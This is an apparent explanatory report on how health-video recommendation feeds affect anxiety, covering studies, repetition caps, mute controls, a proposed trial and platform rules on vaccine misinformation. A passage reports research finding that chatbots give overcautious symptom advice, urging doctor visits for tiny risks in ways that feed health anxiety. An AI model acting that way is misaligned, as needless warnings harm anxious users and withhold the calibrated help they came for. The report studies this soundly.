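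Verma, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2022), in *Examining the impact of sharing COVID-19 misinformation online on mental health*, tried harder to establish cause. They compared 1,288 Twitter users who had shared at least five false posts about COVID-19 with 31,002 who had shared none, matching people on earlier anxiety, habits on Twitter and language. Software scored how anxious each person's posts sounded before and after the first false post. The researchers then calculated

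relative effect = (rise among sharers − rise among others) / rise among others

and got 2.01. If the others' score rose by 0.01, in other words, the sharers' rose by about 0.03. The sharers' later posts scored 0.59 standard deviations higher on average, a medium-sized difference.

The relative effect grew with the number of false posts shared, from 1.08 when the threshold was three posts to 4.64 when it was seven. Misinformation causing anxiety would produce this pattern, but so would growing anxiety leading people to share more misinformation. A frightening event in someone's life could also have prompted both, since matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure. The study measured sharing rather than viewing, so some of the comparison group had presumably seen the same false claims without sharing them. It also relied on anxious wording, which is not a diagnosis.

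None of these researchers randomly assigned people to different health feeds, which would be the best way to test whether the feeds cause anxiety. Verma and colleagues thought such an experiment could be unethical because it would expose people to frightening misinformation. Researchers could avoid that by removing alarming health videos from some people's feeds, much as the browser-extension experiments did with toxic posts, and measuring health anxiety before and after. In the closest study so far, Milli, Carroll and colleagues found that X's algorithm made users slightly more anxious than a chronological feed did. Those feeds contained tweets on every subject, so the result may not apply to a week of videos about tumours.

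### Opposite effects behind one average

Such an experiment would need to report results separately for anxious people. *Position* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2016 study by Doherty-Torstrick and colleagues in which people with high health anxiety felt more anxious after checking symptoms online, while people with low health anxiety felt more relieved.

The Microsoft survey had similar results. In White and Horvitz (2009), *Experiences with Web Search on Medical Concerns and Self Diagnosis*, 38.5% of respondents said that searching had at some time made them more anxious about a condition, and 50.3% said it had made them less anxious. Among the 18 who considered themselves hypochondriacs, this pattern reversed, with 66.8% reporting more anxiety and 31.9% reporting less. Respondents could answer yes to both questions, and 18 is a very small group.

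An average can hide this completely. If a share p of viewers are health-anxious and their worry changes by a, while everyone else's changes by b, then

average change = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose one viewer in ten is health-anxious and a week of symptom videos raises their worry by 10 points on some scale, while the other nine each become 1 point calmer. The average change is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1, or 0.1 points. A company that looked only at the average would conclude that the videos do nothing, although a tenth of its users are much more worried.

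Recommendation makes this more serious because it shows some viewers more health videos than others. If each anxious viewer in the example watches 50 of the videos and everyone else watches 5, the anxious tenth accounts for more than half of all views. Something similar may already happen on health websites. *Use of Web-Based Health Services in Individuals With and Without Symptoms*, a German survey of 471 users, found signs of hypochondria in 25.5% of them, compared with an estimated 6.7% of the general population. The researchers had advertised the survey mainly on health information sites, so the sample reflects those sites' visitors.

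Vulnerability may also change over time. Apostol, Trifu and colleagues (2026), in *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety*, surveyed 96 Romanian adults and found more cyberchondria among those who cope badly with uncertainty. Dwelling on problems statistically explained over half of that link, and it was more closely linked to cyberchondria in people who had recently had a sudden illness or operation. The researchers had calculated that they needed 166 participants, so these findings are only suggestive. But it is plausible that someone who could once watch a video about heart attacks calmly would find it hard to bear after a night in hospital with chest pain.

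### Alarming and false, or alarming and true

People often treat alarming content and misleading content as the same problem. The *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor's death was both alarming and misleading, and a correction that supplied the missing facts could address the fear.

Other content frightens people even though each statement in it is true. In rare cases, a slipped disc can press on the nerves that control the bladder, which needs emergency surgery. A patient's truthful video about this could save someone from permanent damage. But suppose it happens to one patient in 1,000 (an invented figure), and 8 of the 20 back-pain videos in a viewer's feed this week are about it. If she judged the risk by her feed, she would put it at 40%, even though all eight videos are accurate.

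White and Horvitz explain the error with two habits of judgement. People tend to neglect base rates (how common something is), and they judge events to be more likely when examples come easily to mind. Repetition in a feed encourages both habits.

Reliable sources don't necessarily prevent anxiety. In White and Horvitz's browsing records, the sessions that escalated contained a larger share of medical pages from university, government and non-profit web addresses (25%) than the sessions that moved to harmless causes (19%). Such addresses are only a rough sign of quality. But among the 198 survey respondents who had become more anxious, 64% blamed the mention of serious illnesses and only 28% blamed the reliability of the source.

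Leaving out how rare something is can have the same result. Guo and colleagues cite tests in which two AI search tools answered questions about the complications of medical procedures. The answers followed their sources, but at most 5% of them mentioned that the complications were rare. The Luoyang study can't separate the two harms, because its "warning" category depends on whether a video stresses bad outcomes, and nobody checked whether the videos patients saw were true.

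Demoting misleading videos would therefore leave much of this anxiety in place. A penalty based on the chance that a video misleads barely lowers the score of a true story about a rare complication, even if the viewer has already watched many similar stories.

### False reassurance

Content can also leave people calmer than they ought to be. If the woman with the sore back begins to lose feeling in her legs, a friendly video saying that a diet heals slipped discs may persuade her to put off seeing a doctor. An anxiety questionnaire would record her calm as an improvement. An accurate video saying that most back pain passes in a few weeks can have the same effect, even though waiting is dangerous for her.

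Some alarm is useful because it leads people who are ill to see a doctor. In the Microsoft survey, 122 people said that something they read online had led them to see a doctor when they probably wouldn't have otherwise. For 73% of them, the appointment showed that the worry was unjustified. White and Horvitz conclude that the rest, about 33 people, had a condition that warranted the visit. That number may be too high, because the question asked only whether the appointment had reassured them, and some people stay worried whatever a doctor tells them. But even if only half of the 33 were ill, a search engine that had calmed all 122 would have kept about 16 people from care they needed.

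Frightening people doesn't reliably send them to a doctor. To their surprise, Philipp and White found signs that viewing alarming pages may briefly reduce care-seeking. They inferred care-seeking from later searches, such as for a local specialist, and had no record of doctor visits. Some people may have read more instead of making an appointment, and others may have been too frightened to want an answer.

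## How can health recommendations be tailored without raising anxiety?

A platform can tailor health videos to a person only by using what it knows about them. The most useful signals are the symptoms they search for, the illnesses they watch videos about and the moments when they stop scrolling. Worried people produce more of all three, so a ranker that follows these signals closely can make them more worried.

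*An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* (Gaysynsky, Heley and Chou, 2022) gives the example of a health campaign that sends advice about healthy pregnancy to someone who has recently miscarried. The advice may be accurate, and it would have been welcome a month earlier. But the campaign's staff can't see that it now causes distress, and the recipient may not know how to stop the messages.

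Giving up on tailoring would also do harm. General advice about healthy eating can be wrong for someone with kidney disease, who may have to limit foods that are good for most people. Platforms should try to avoid only the anxiety that exceeds the risk, since a video that frightens someone with signs of a stroke into calling an ambulance may save their life. This is hard because a platform rarely has enough information to judge the risk. A viewing history can show that someone watched a video about headaches, but not whether their headache came from a late night or has been getting worse for a month.

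### Limits on repetition

The simplest option is to limit how many videos about one frightening subject a person sees. TikTok and YouTube already do this for some subjects. In December 2021, TikTok (2021) said it was testing ways to avoid showing a series of videos about extreme dieting, sadness or breakups, which could be fine individually but "problematic if viewed in clusters". Grover and Wang, two TikTok executives, later explained that software checks a set of videos eligible for recommendation and, if several share a theme such as sadness, replaces some of them with videos about other topics.

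YouTube limits repeated recommendations, only for teenagers, of videos that idealise certain bodies, weights or fitness levels, and of videos showing intimidation or fights without contact. According to The Star's *YouTube to better protect teens from content idealising body types* (2024), the company extended these limits worldwide in September 2024. Its advisers had told it that teenagers are more likely than adults to form negative beliefs about themselves after repeatedly seeing messages about ideal standards.

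Neither company mentions physical illness among the themes it limits, so a series of truthful videos about brain tumours would probably fall outside both policies. YouTube's reason for protecting only teenagers also applies less well to illness, because an adult who has recently been in hospital may be more vulnerable than a healthy teenager.

The companies give no figures for how much repetition their limits prevent, and the outside evidence is discouraging. In the TikTok audit of January 2026, accounts that lingered on mental health videos still received many more of them, although some of those videos were supportive and TikTok may have limited only the saddest. The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) reports the European Commission's preliminary view, reached in November 2026, that TikTok's efforts to vary its feed had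 not sufficiently reduced repetition, including of videos about mental health and body image. TikTok can still contest this. YouTube's limits also seem incomplete. Geekweek's *Nowe przepisy nie wystarczyły. YouTube poleca dzieciom niebezpieczne treści*, a Polish news report, relays a BBC finding that YouTube's recommendations to teenagers still include videos promoting extreme dieting.

### Two brain-tumour videos after a headache

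Suppose a man with a headache watches two videos about brain tumours to the end. The table shows the next ten videos in his feed, first ranked by predicted engagement and then with a cap of two alarming videos per illness. All the numbers are invented.

| Place | Engagement ranking | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tumour: "My doctor ignored my headache" (0.82) | Tumour: "My doctor ignored my headache" (0.82) |
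| 2 | Tumour: a young father's diagnosis (0.80) | Tumour: a young father's diagnosis (0.80) |
| 3 | Tumour: signs people miss (0.78) | Cooking (0.76) |
| 4 | Cooking (0.76) | Football (0.73) |
| 5 | Tumour: waking up after surgery (0.74) | Comedy (0.70) |
| 6 | Football (0.73) | Travel (0.68) |
| 7 | Tumour: a widow's story (0.72) | Music (0.66) |
| 8 | Comedy (0.70) | Gardening (0.65) |
| 9 | Tumour: a second opinion (0.69) | Common causes of headaches (0.62) |
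| 10 | Travel (0.68) | Film trailer (0.60) |

The cap cuts the tumour videos from six to two but lowers total predicted engagement by only about 5%, from 7.42 to 7.02, because the replacements are almost as popular. But the cap keeps the two most engaging tumour videos, which may well be the most frightening, and drops the one about warning signs.

That could matter a great deal to a viewer who has a tumour. Suppose 100,000 people are in this man's position, one in 1,000 of them has a tumour, and the video about warning signs would prompt those 100 people to see a doctor. Engagement ranking shows the video to all 100, while the cap hides it from them. But with the cap, each of the other 99,900 people sees four fewer tumour videos, which is about 4,000 fewer alarming recommendations for every ill person who misses the warning. No formula can determine whether that is a good trade, because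 it depends on how much distress each video causes and how many of the 100 would have acted on the warning.

A platform can avoid most of the trade-off by choosing the two videos differently. If it replaces the young father's story with the video about warning signs, total predicted engagement falls by only another 0.02 and all 100 people still get the warning. A calm video on when a headache needs a doctor would be even better, and wouldn't count towards the cap.

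Someone who already knows they have a brain tumour may want to hear from other patients, but the cap removes most of those stories. Grover and Wang say that experts routinely warn TikTok against shutting out people's accounts of difficult emotions, because this can increase isolation and stigma. The cap should therefore not apply to searches or followed accounts, and patients should be able to lift it. Some anxious people would lift it too, but they would at least have to choose to see more of these stories.

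A cap of two alarming videos per illness would still allow eight out of ten videos to be frightening, with two each about tumours, aneurysms, meningitis and multiple sclerosis. A platform would also need a cap across all illnesses.

### Common causes first, and what to do about them

A platform can also order the possible causes of a symptom by likelihood rather than by how alarming they are, so that a person worried about a headache sees videos about tension, poor sleep and caffeine withdrawal before any about tumours. This should help, because White and Horvitz found that many people read the order of search results as a ranking of likelihood.

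But ordering by likelihood depends on accurate estimates. In *Sorting out symptoms*, Middleton, Butt and colleagues (2016) cite a review in which online symptom checkers predicted the correct diagnosis in only 34% of test cases. Those tools use symptoms that people report, while a feed's estimates rely on viewing habits. Ordering by likelihood also puts the tumour last for the few people who have one, so the list needs a clear statement of which signs call for urgent care.

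Middleton and colleagues worked for Babylon, which sold an automated triage service, and argue for dropping the list of diagnoses altogether. A person with a headache needs to know whether to go to hospital, see a doctor, ask a pharmacist or rest at home, and can decide that without reading a list of ten diseases. Babylon's software asked roughly ten to twelve multiple-choice questions. Certain answers, such as chest pain together with shortness of breath, led directly to advice to seek emergency care. The others added or subtracted points according to how worrying a doctor would find them. The software then gave only the most urgent advice the answers triggered.

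Advice on where to seek care can still frighten people if it is too cautious. In the review that Middleton and colleagues cite, earlier triage tools gave the right advice in 80% of emergencies but in only 33% of cases that people could safely treat at home. Since home care is the least urgent advice, every error in those cases told someone to seek care they didn't need. One tool recommended emergency care for everybody, an approach that never misses an emergency but gives a person with a cold the same advice as a person having a heart attack.

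Babylon tested its own software by hiring actors to present 102 written cases to doctors, nurses and the app, then comparing the advice. This tested whether the advice was right, but because the patients were actors, it couldn't show whether real patients would have felt less worried.

Overcaution matters more when users are already anxious about their health. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which over half the users of a symptom-checking app scored above the clinical threshold for health anxiety.

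A feed can favour videos that pair a risk with an action, even though it can't ask everyone who watches a headache video twelve questions. For example, "See a doctor this week if your headaches are new, getting worse and come with vomiting" gives viewers a way to check whether the warning applies to them and a reason to stop watching if it doesn't, whereas "This headache could be a tumour" leaves them with nothing to do except keep watching. Pairing risks with actions might also help with a problem Philipp and White noticed, that alarming pages may briefly discourage people from seeking care.

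Recommending an action works less well when people can do little about the risk, as with some inherited diseases. The action can also add to their anxiety. Guo and colleagues warn that advice to monitor symptoms can encourage compulsive checking when the risk is low. "Check your moles every month" is reasonable for most people, but someone with health anxiety may check them every hour. A safer message would also say when to stop checking.

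### Do "not interested" buttons work?

Another option is to let people mute a subject. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) is the most detailed test of such controls. In August 2022, the researchers ran 140 scripted YouTube accounts, divided among four topics: the American left, the American right, the far-right "alt-right" and criticism of religion. Each account watched 40 videos on its topic, for up to 30 minutes each, which raised the topic's share of the homepage to between 20% and 37% on average. Each account then tried a single method of removing the topic, repeating it 40 times.

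| What the account did | Average change in the topic's share of the homepage |
|---|---|
| Pressed "not interested" on a recommended video | −88% |
| Deleted watched videos from its history | −77% |
| Pressed "don't recommend channel" | −49% |
| Disliked videos it had watched | −45% |
| Watched neutral news videos | −38% |
| Opened recommended videos and disliked them | −30% |
| Only refreshed the page | +32% |

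"Not interested" worked best, significantly reducing homepage recommendations on all four topics. But no action made a clear difference to the recommendations beside a video, so a man who had cleared tumour videos from his homepage could still find more beside the next one he opened. With only five accounts for each action on each topic, the order of the middle rows is uncertain. Few people would press a button 40 times, and the study didn't cover health videos or the Shorts feed.

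After an account used "Don't recommend channel", almost none of the remaining videos on the topic came from the blocked channels, but other channels filled much of the gap. The button is therefore a poor way to avoid an illness that hundreds of creators talk about. Yet in Liu and colleagues' survey of American adults, those who had used the buttons rated it more effective than "not interested", at 4.1 out of 5 against 3.4. An earlier study with real users, which Liu and colleagues describe, also found that the channel button worked best. Its participants could reject whichever videos they chose, so it didn't test how well the buttons remove a whole subject.

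The survey also found that 44% of people didn't know "not interested" existed. A button can't help them however well it works.

TikTok (2025) introduced Manage Topics, which lets people adjust how often a subject appears. The Independent's *TikTok finally gives users control over what they see* reports that these settings can reduce a topic, such as travel or sport, but can't remove it entirely. A separate keyword filter uses AI to catch synonyms, so filtering out "brain tumour" might also hide "glioma". People can also reset the feed as if they had just joined, but the recommender then learns from their new behaviour, so someone who still stops scrolling at every tumour video would soon get a similar feed again.

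According to The Brussels Times, the European Commission's preliminary view is that pressing "not interested" on TikTok may not be enough to change the recommendations, and that the system gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something. If so, the control fails the people who need it most, such as anxious viewers who may ask for fewer tumour videos and still be unable to look away from the next one. The ranker should give more weight to that considered request than to viewing time, which may reflect fear.

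Controls also have to work as advertised. Priyadarshini (2026), in *TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, and YouTube are failing kids with broken safety features*, reports that a study of 86 child safety features on those platforms found more than half of them broken, hard to find or missing.

Muting has drawbacks even when it works. A filter for "tumour" would hide a calm video about common causes of headaches if it mentioned tumours once to say how rare they are. Avoiding every reminder of an illness can also prolong health anxiety, because the person never learns that they can cope with the reminders. A mute that expired after perhaps a month would give relief without making the avoidance permanent.

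### Asking before tailoring

Platforms do most of their tailoring without asking users what they want. Gaysynsky and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which about 74% of Facebook users hadn't known that the company kept a list of their traits and interests for advertisers, and 51% were uncomfortable with it. A platform could instead ask, "You've watched two videos about brain tumours. Would you like more, fewer or none?"

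An experiment on fitness advice suggests that people would welcome a choice in how recommendations are tailored to them. In *When Recommender Systems Snoop into Social Media, Users Trust them Less*, Sun, Drivas and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 341 people to a system that recommended fitness plans in one of six ways. Some versions used the person's own preferences or history, and others used their social media activity or that of their friends. Using social media data raised privacy concerns and made people feel that their identity was threatened. People preferred recommendations based on their stated preferences. Half the participants could switch to a different method, and this choice increased their trust by giving them more sense of control and lowering their privacy concerns.

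People might object more strongly to the use of their social media data when the subject is tumours rather than fitness plans, because a possible illness is much more sensitive. But the participants knew they were using a health recommender, while people scrolling through a feed may never notice that anyone has drawn a conclusion about their health.

A larger survey links privacy and trust in health feeds themselves. Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Side of Algorithms*, questioned 1,051 social media users in China in late 2023. All of them had come across recommended health information. People who worried more about others seeing or misusing their data trusted that information less. The standardised coefficient was −0.55, meaning that a rise of one standard deviation in concern went with a fall of about half a standard deviation in trust. Concern had only a weak direct link to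 engagement (−0.12), but trust had a strong one (0.58). The link that runs through trust is therefore

−0.55 × 0.58 ≈ −0.32

and the total is about −0.44. People who believed that companies handled data openly had more trust in the recommendations (0.35).

These are correlations from one survey, so they can't show that better privacy would raise trust. People who already distrust a platform may doubt both its data practices and its health videos. More trust isn't always better, since some recommended health information is misleading. Ou and colleagues' results give a company a commercial reason to ask permission, but they don't show that asking makes anyone less anxious.

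The question could even alarm someone who had half forgotten the two tumour videos, and they might wonder why TikTok thinks they are ill. A general question, such as whether they want to see stories about serious illness, would reveal less and cover more. Like the prompts in Compass, it would have to appear rarely enough that people keep answering.

Tailoring to anxiety itself is harder to justify. A platform could try to detect health-anxious users and cap only their feeds, but it would hold a list of people with a probable mental health problem. Guo and colleagues oppose giving such information to AI companies and think systems should avoid needlessly alarming anyone. A default cap fits that view because it protects anxious people without identifying them.

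### Recommending a way out

Capping and muting change which videos appear, but an anxious person may also need help to stop watching. In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) simulated a recommender with two parts. One gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. The other gains a point when the user avoids the content and loses one when a session runs long.

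The simulated users choose partly by habit and partly by planning ahead:

value of an action = b × planned value + (1 − b) × habitual value

Users with b near 1 think about later consequences, while those with b near 0 repeat whatever has recently felt rewarding. Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations for each type of user and compared the results with a recommender optimized only for engagement. Under that recommender, users who found most content addictive mostly ended up in addiction-like patterns. These patterns were less common when the two parts learned separately, but many users eventually left the platform. When both parts learned from every interaction, more users settled into moderate use, and Livella and colleagues report no loss of engagement.

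That result is promising for a company that fears losing users, but the simulation represents users with equations and gives the content no subject, so it treats an hour of comedy the same as an hour of tumour stories. For health content, the timing would also matter. A system that ended the session straight after a frightening video would leave the viewer afraid and without an explanation, so it should show something useful first.

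### Recommenders built for patients

*Health Document Presentation in Patient-Centered Recommender Systems with Carousel Interfaces*, by Rahdari, Brusilovsky and colleagues, describes HELPeR, a recommender for people with ovarian cancer and their caregivers. Unlike a feed, HELPeR recommends only documents its developers have checked and lets the patient choose the subject, which should reduce needless worry. The system keeps a detailed record of each patient's interests and knowledge, but the record doesn't show which of several concerns she wants to read about that day, so HELPeR displays several rows of articles, called carousels, each about one likely topic. A patient who wants to read about fatigue can choose that row and skip the one about recurrence until she wants to read it.

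Rahdari and colleagues tested AI-written titles and two-sentence summaries for the articles. Three experts accepted only 55% of the first 300 without changes. After the team wrote clearer rules for judging them and added a way to report other problems, three nursing students accepted 78.7% without changes and another 20% with small edits. The improvement reflects the change of judges and rules as much as the quality of the summaries. The team didn't ask patients how the summaries made them feel. Even an accurate 25-word summary about ovarian cancer could raise anxiety if it opens with the survival rate.

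Evaluations of health recommenders generally seem to overlook anxiety. *Do recommender systems function in the health domain* (Su, Guan and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 38 studies and reported a consensus that safety should come before user satisfaction. Yet none of the studies lists anxiety among its measures, while 23 list accuracy, usually meaning how well the system predicts a choice or a rating. Most of the systems recommended food, where fear matters less, but even the studies of medical information measured usefulness, satisfaction or trust instead.

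A more recent plan to review how researchers test these systems, *Evaluation of health recommender systems* (Ananthakrishnan, Milne-Ives and colleagues, 2024), may not fill the gap. The team notes that online health information can affect anxiety, but their form for recording results lists accuracy, health outcomes, engagement, drop-out rates and satisfaction. Anxiety would therefore appear only if a study had counted it as a health outcome. The team also found that earlier evaluations had mixed results and quality. Some were randomised trials, while others asked people for a rating after one use or involved no users.

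### When caution does harm

Companies that make chatbots face a similar choice over how to answer questions about symptoms. Guo and colleagues argue that these companies have pushed chatbots too far towards "better safe than sorry", and suspect that concern about liability is part of the reason. An answer that recommends seeing a doctor about a tiny risk may suit most people, but for someone with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), it can confirm the fear and lead to repeated checking, needless tests or avoidance of ordinary foods.

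To illustrate the problem, researchers put 21 questions to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Qwen in August 2025. Two team members who have or have had OCD wrote the questions from real or imagined worries. One question described chest pain that doctors had judged harmless more than 20 times. The test is too small to show how common overcaution is, and a second rater often labeled the answers differently. It also looked only for excessive caution, so it can't show whether a less cautious chatbot would miss more emergencies.

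The case for caution is that a chatbot can't examine anyone, and that a missed heart attack is far worse than a wasted appointment. Both views fit a simple rule. If p is the chance of a serious illness, L is the harm of missing it and c is the harm of an unnecessary warning, the chatbot should recommend a doctor when

p × L > c

If missing a serious problem does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless warning, the chatbot should warn whenever the chance of a serious problem is above one in 1,000. Guo and colleagues argue that a needless warning does more harm to an anxious person. If it does five times as much, the threshold rises to one in 200. The 20 earlier examinations also make a serious problem less likely, unless the pain has changed. A cautious answer can therefore be right for a stranger with new chest pain and wrong for the person in Guo and colleagues' question. The chatbot has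 to ask questions to find out which of them it is talking to, which a feed can't do.

### A trial that would answer the question

None of this research shows that any way of tailoring health recommendations reduces anxiety. A randomised trial could test whether removing alarming videos from some people's feeds reduces their anxiety.

The trial would need four groups:

1. The ordinary feed.
2. A cap on alarming videos about each illness and across all illnesses.
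3. The same cap, with some of the freed places going to videos that say how common a cause is and what to do.
4. A feed that asks people what health content they want and gives their answer more weight than their viewing time.

Comparing the second and third groups would show whether reducing alarm is enough or people also need better information. The platform would have to take part, since browser extensions don't work in the phone apps where people watch most short videos.

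The main outcome should be health anxiety, measured with a standard questionnaire such as the Short Health Anxiety Inventory at the start and after one week, three months and six months. In a shorter trial, researchers could mistake brief relief for a lasting change. To test knowledge, they could ask participants how many people in 1,000 with a new headache have a brain tumour, and which signs need urgent care. To measure satisfaction, they would need both a survey and a count of the people still using the app.

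Care-seeking is the hardest outcome to measure, because neither more nor fewer visits would be good in itself. Doctors could review consenting participants' symptoms and medical records without knowing which feed each person had seen, then judge whether each visit was necessary and whether anyone had waited too long. A cap would count as a failure if it lowered anxiety by leading ill people to stay at home.

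The researchers would have to plan from the start to analyze anxious users separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups, a trial needs about 1,570 people in each. If one user in ten is health-anxious, an ordinary sample would need 15,700 people per group to include that many. Recruiting anxious people deliberately would be far cheaper. With 2,000 anxious and 2,000 other users in each of the four groups, to allow for dropouts, the trial would need 16,000 participants, less than twice the number Stray and colleagues recruited for their test of political feeds.

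Even a trial of that size couldn't show whether a cap delays the diagnosis of brain tumours. There is about one new case per 10,000 people a year, so 16,000 participants would have roughly one case in six months. The trial could test whether people recognise the warning signs and act on more common emergencies. To detect the rarest harms, the platform would have to introduce the cap region by region, and researchers would have to compare cancer records over several years.

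## Who decides what counts as misleading, and what does the law require?

A platform can cap alarming videos if someone can recognise what frightens people, but to demote or label misleading videos it needs someone to judge whether their health claims fit the evidence. That judgement supplies m, the probability that a video misleads, in the re-ranking formula S = u − λm. A company can choose λ, the weight on avoiding misleading people, as a matter of policy, but it usually has to get m from people who know some medicine or from software that copies their judgements.

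### Possible judges of health claims

Platforms usually rely on health agencies to decide what counts as misleading. Agencies employ specialists to review all the evidence on a question, and a platform can apply one page of their guidance to thousands of videos. But the guidance can change, as when the CDC advised healthy people not to wear masks in early 2020, then recommended them in April. In February 2021 Facebook, after consulting the World Health Organization (WHO) and others, began removing posts that called COVID-19 man-made. It stopped in May because the origin of the virus was still under investigation. Agencies should revise their advice as evidence improves, but Facebook was wrong to remove posts for disagreeing with a provisional view.

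Accredited clinicians know what patients believe. A review by Kbaier, Kane and colleagues describes a North Carolina survey in which 94.2% of health practitioners had encountered misinformation from patients in the previous year. The review concludes that practitioners are still best placed to combat it. But a medical licence doesn't guarantee that everything a doctor says is true. Andrew Wakefield was a doctor when he claimed in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, in 1998 that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine was linked to autism. The claim still circulates, although a large body of evidence has refuted it.

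Fact-checkers examine one claim at a time and publish their reasoning, so anyone can look for errors in it. But they can check relatively few claims, and companies limit which ones. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, points out that Meta exempted politicians' speech from its programme, which left out some of the people with the largest audiences for claims about vaccines.

Crowds of users can cover more posts and don't depend on one institution. X's Community Notes system publishes a user's note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. A simplified version of the calculation is

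rating = h + v × f

Here v is a rater's viewpoint (+1 or −1), f is how much the note appeals to one side, and h is the note's helpfulness after accounting for viewpoint. If the two sides rate a note about cyanide in apricot seeds 0.9 and 0.7, h is 0.8. If one side rates a note about vaccines and autism 1.0 and the other rates it 0, h is only 0.5, even if nine in ten raters belong to the first side and the plain average is 0.9. With a threshold of 0.6, X would publish the first note but not the second. This stops a majority from outvoting everyone else, but it also blocks accurate notes on the most divisive subjects.

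Only classifiers can assess every video on a large platform. They reproduce the judgements in their training data, including any mistakes, until someone retrains them. People also learn to evade classifiers. Kbaier, Kane and colleagues describe anti-vaccine groups, one with around 250,000 members, that used codes such as a carrot emoji to get past software that looked for words.

A platform that consults all five gets overlapping opinions, because fact-checkers and doctors rely on agencies, crowds cite fact-checkers, and classifiers learn from any of them. An error by a major agency can therefore spread to the rest. Some of the writers whose papers Pope and colleagues reviewed doubt that a neutral gatekeeper exists. They accuse reporters of passing on claims they had no time to check, and journals of neglecting peer review to save time or earn fees. Scientific evidence can't replace a gatekeeper,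 because someone has to interpret it.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Until November 2025, the CDC told parents that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism. It then rewrote its *Autism and Vaccines* page at the direction of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a longtime anti-vaccine activist, as Koda reported for CNN. In the new version, the agency calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that research hasn't ruled out a link with the vaccines given to babies.

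The heading above that text is still "Vaccines do not cause Autism", followed by an asterisk. In an earlier footnote, the CDC said it kept the heading because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the chair of the Senate health committee, who also had a say over the administration's nominee to run the agency. In July 2026 the CDC replaced the footnote with a statement that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. Cassidy called this a sign of good faith and backed the nominee, although the claim about infant vaccines remained, according to CIDRAP's *Cassidy clears the way for CDC nominee*. Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) reports that he still thinks the page will frighten some parents out of vaccinating their children.

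The CDC's best argument is about vaccines that researchers have studied less than MMR. It quotes a 2012 Institute of Medicine review that found the evidence on the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine "inadequate to accept or reject a causal relationship" with autism. A 2021 update found no new studies. That is a real gap in the research on one vaccine, but it isn't a reason to suspect the vaccine. No study can rule out every possible effect, however small, so by a standard that requires this, nobody could say that anything doesn't cause autism.

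The agency also uses evidence selectively. It cites a large Danish study that found no increased risk from the aluminium in vaccines, but picks out one result from the supplementary tables, a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram among children born from 2007 to 2018. A study that makes 50 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold should produce two or three such results by chance. In July 2026 the page still cited a retracted study of the hepatitis B vaccine, according to NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*.

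Other bodies disagree with the CDC. A WHO committee examined 31 studies published between 2010 and August 2025 and again found no causal link between vaccines and autism, including for vaccines containing aluminium (UN News, *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism*, 2025). Groups representing doctors, patients and autistic people called the link disproven (AAFP, *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups*, 2025). Kennedy's own research had produced no evidence of a link by August 2026, according to CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls*. President Trump nevertheless ordered a reduction in childhood vaccines that month.

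### Platform rules that depend on health authorities

YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* bans medical misinformation that contradicts local health authorities' guidance and poses a serious risk of egregious harm. An earlier version also named the WHO. Read literally, the two versions differ in a way that matters for US videos about autism.

| Claim in the video | The CDC's text | The WHO's conclusion | Earlier YouTube rule | Current YouTube rule |
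|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The MMR vaccine causes autism" | Goes further than the CDC | Contradicts it | Banned by name | Banned by name |
| "Studies haven't ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism" | Agrees | Contradicts it | Banned, because of the WHO | Apparently allowed |
| "Vaccines do not cause autism" | Contradicts it, but matches the heading | Agrees | Banned, because of the CDC | Banned, because of the CDC |

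YouTube presumably doesn't remove videos for telling parents that vaccines don't cause autism. If so, its staff are using judgement that the policy doesn't describe. YouTube does warn that its rules may lag behind official guidance and may not cover all of it. It has added an exception for content in the public interest, such as campaign speeches and debates over government actions, so a politician's false claim about vaccines could stay up.

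YouTube has also retired its remaining separate COVID-19 policies, citing the reduced burden of disease. It still bans promoting apricot seeds as a treatment, but no longer lists the claim that abortion causes breast cancer among its examples of violations. FOX 29's *YouTube reversing bans on creators flagged for COVID and election misinformation* reports that YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, confirmed in 2025 that creators banned under YouTube's COVID-19 and election rules could return.

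Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and use Community Notes instead. Fact-checkers' ratings had lowered a post's place in the feed, but the notes don't. In the formula, this means Meta stopped using one of its estimates of m for US posts. Mark Zuckerberg justified the decision partly as a way to reduce censorship. PolitiFact replied that fact-checkers never had the power to remove anything, and that Meta made those decisions itself.

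Meta still consults health organisations and removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent harm, and its rule on vaccines depends on public health authorities. It is stricter with advertisers. Its *Vaccine Discouragement* rules forbid them to discourage vaccination or contradict health authorities' guidance on it. Read literally, those rules would stop an American paediatrician from paying to advertise that vaccines don't cause autism, because that would contradict the CDC.

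Following local authorities is also difficult on a global platform. Meta told its Oversight Board, the body that reviews its content decisions, that country-by-country rules on COVID-19 would be unclear, unfair and prone to error. Yet after the global emergency ended, Meta (2022) kept its COVID-19 rules only in countries that still had an emergency declaration. Under local rules, the same video about autism could be acceptable in Texas and misleading in France.

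### What to do when official bodies disagree

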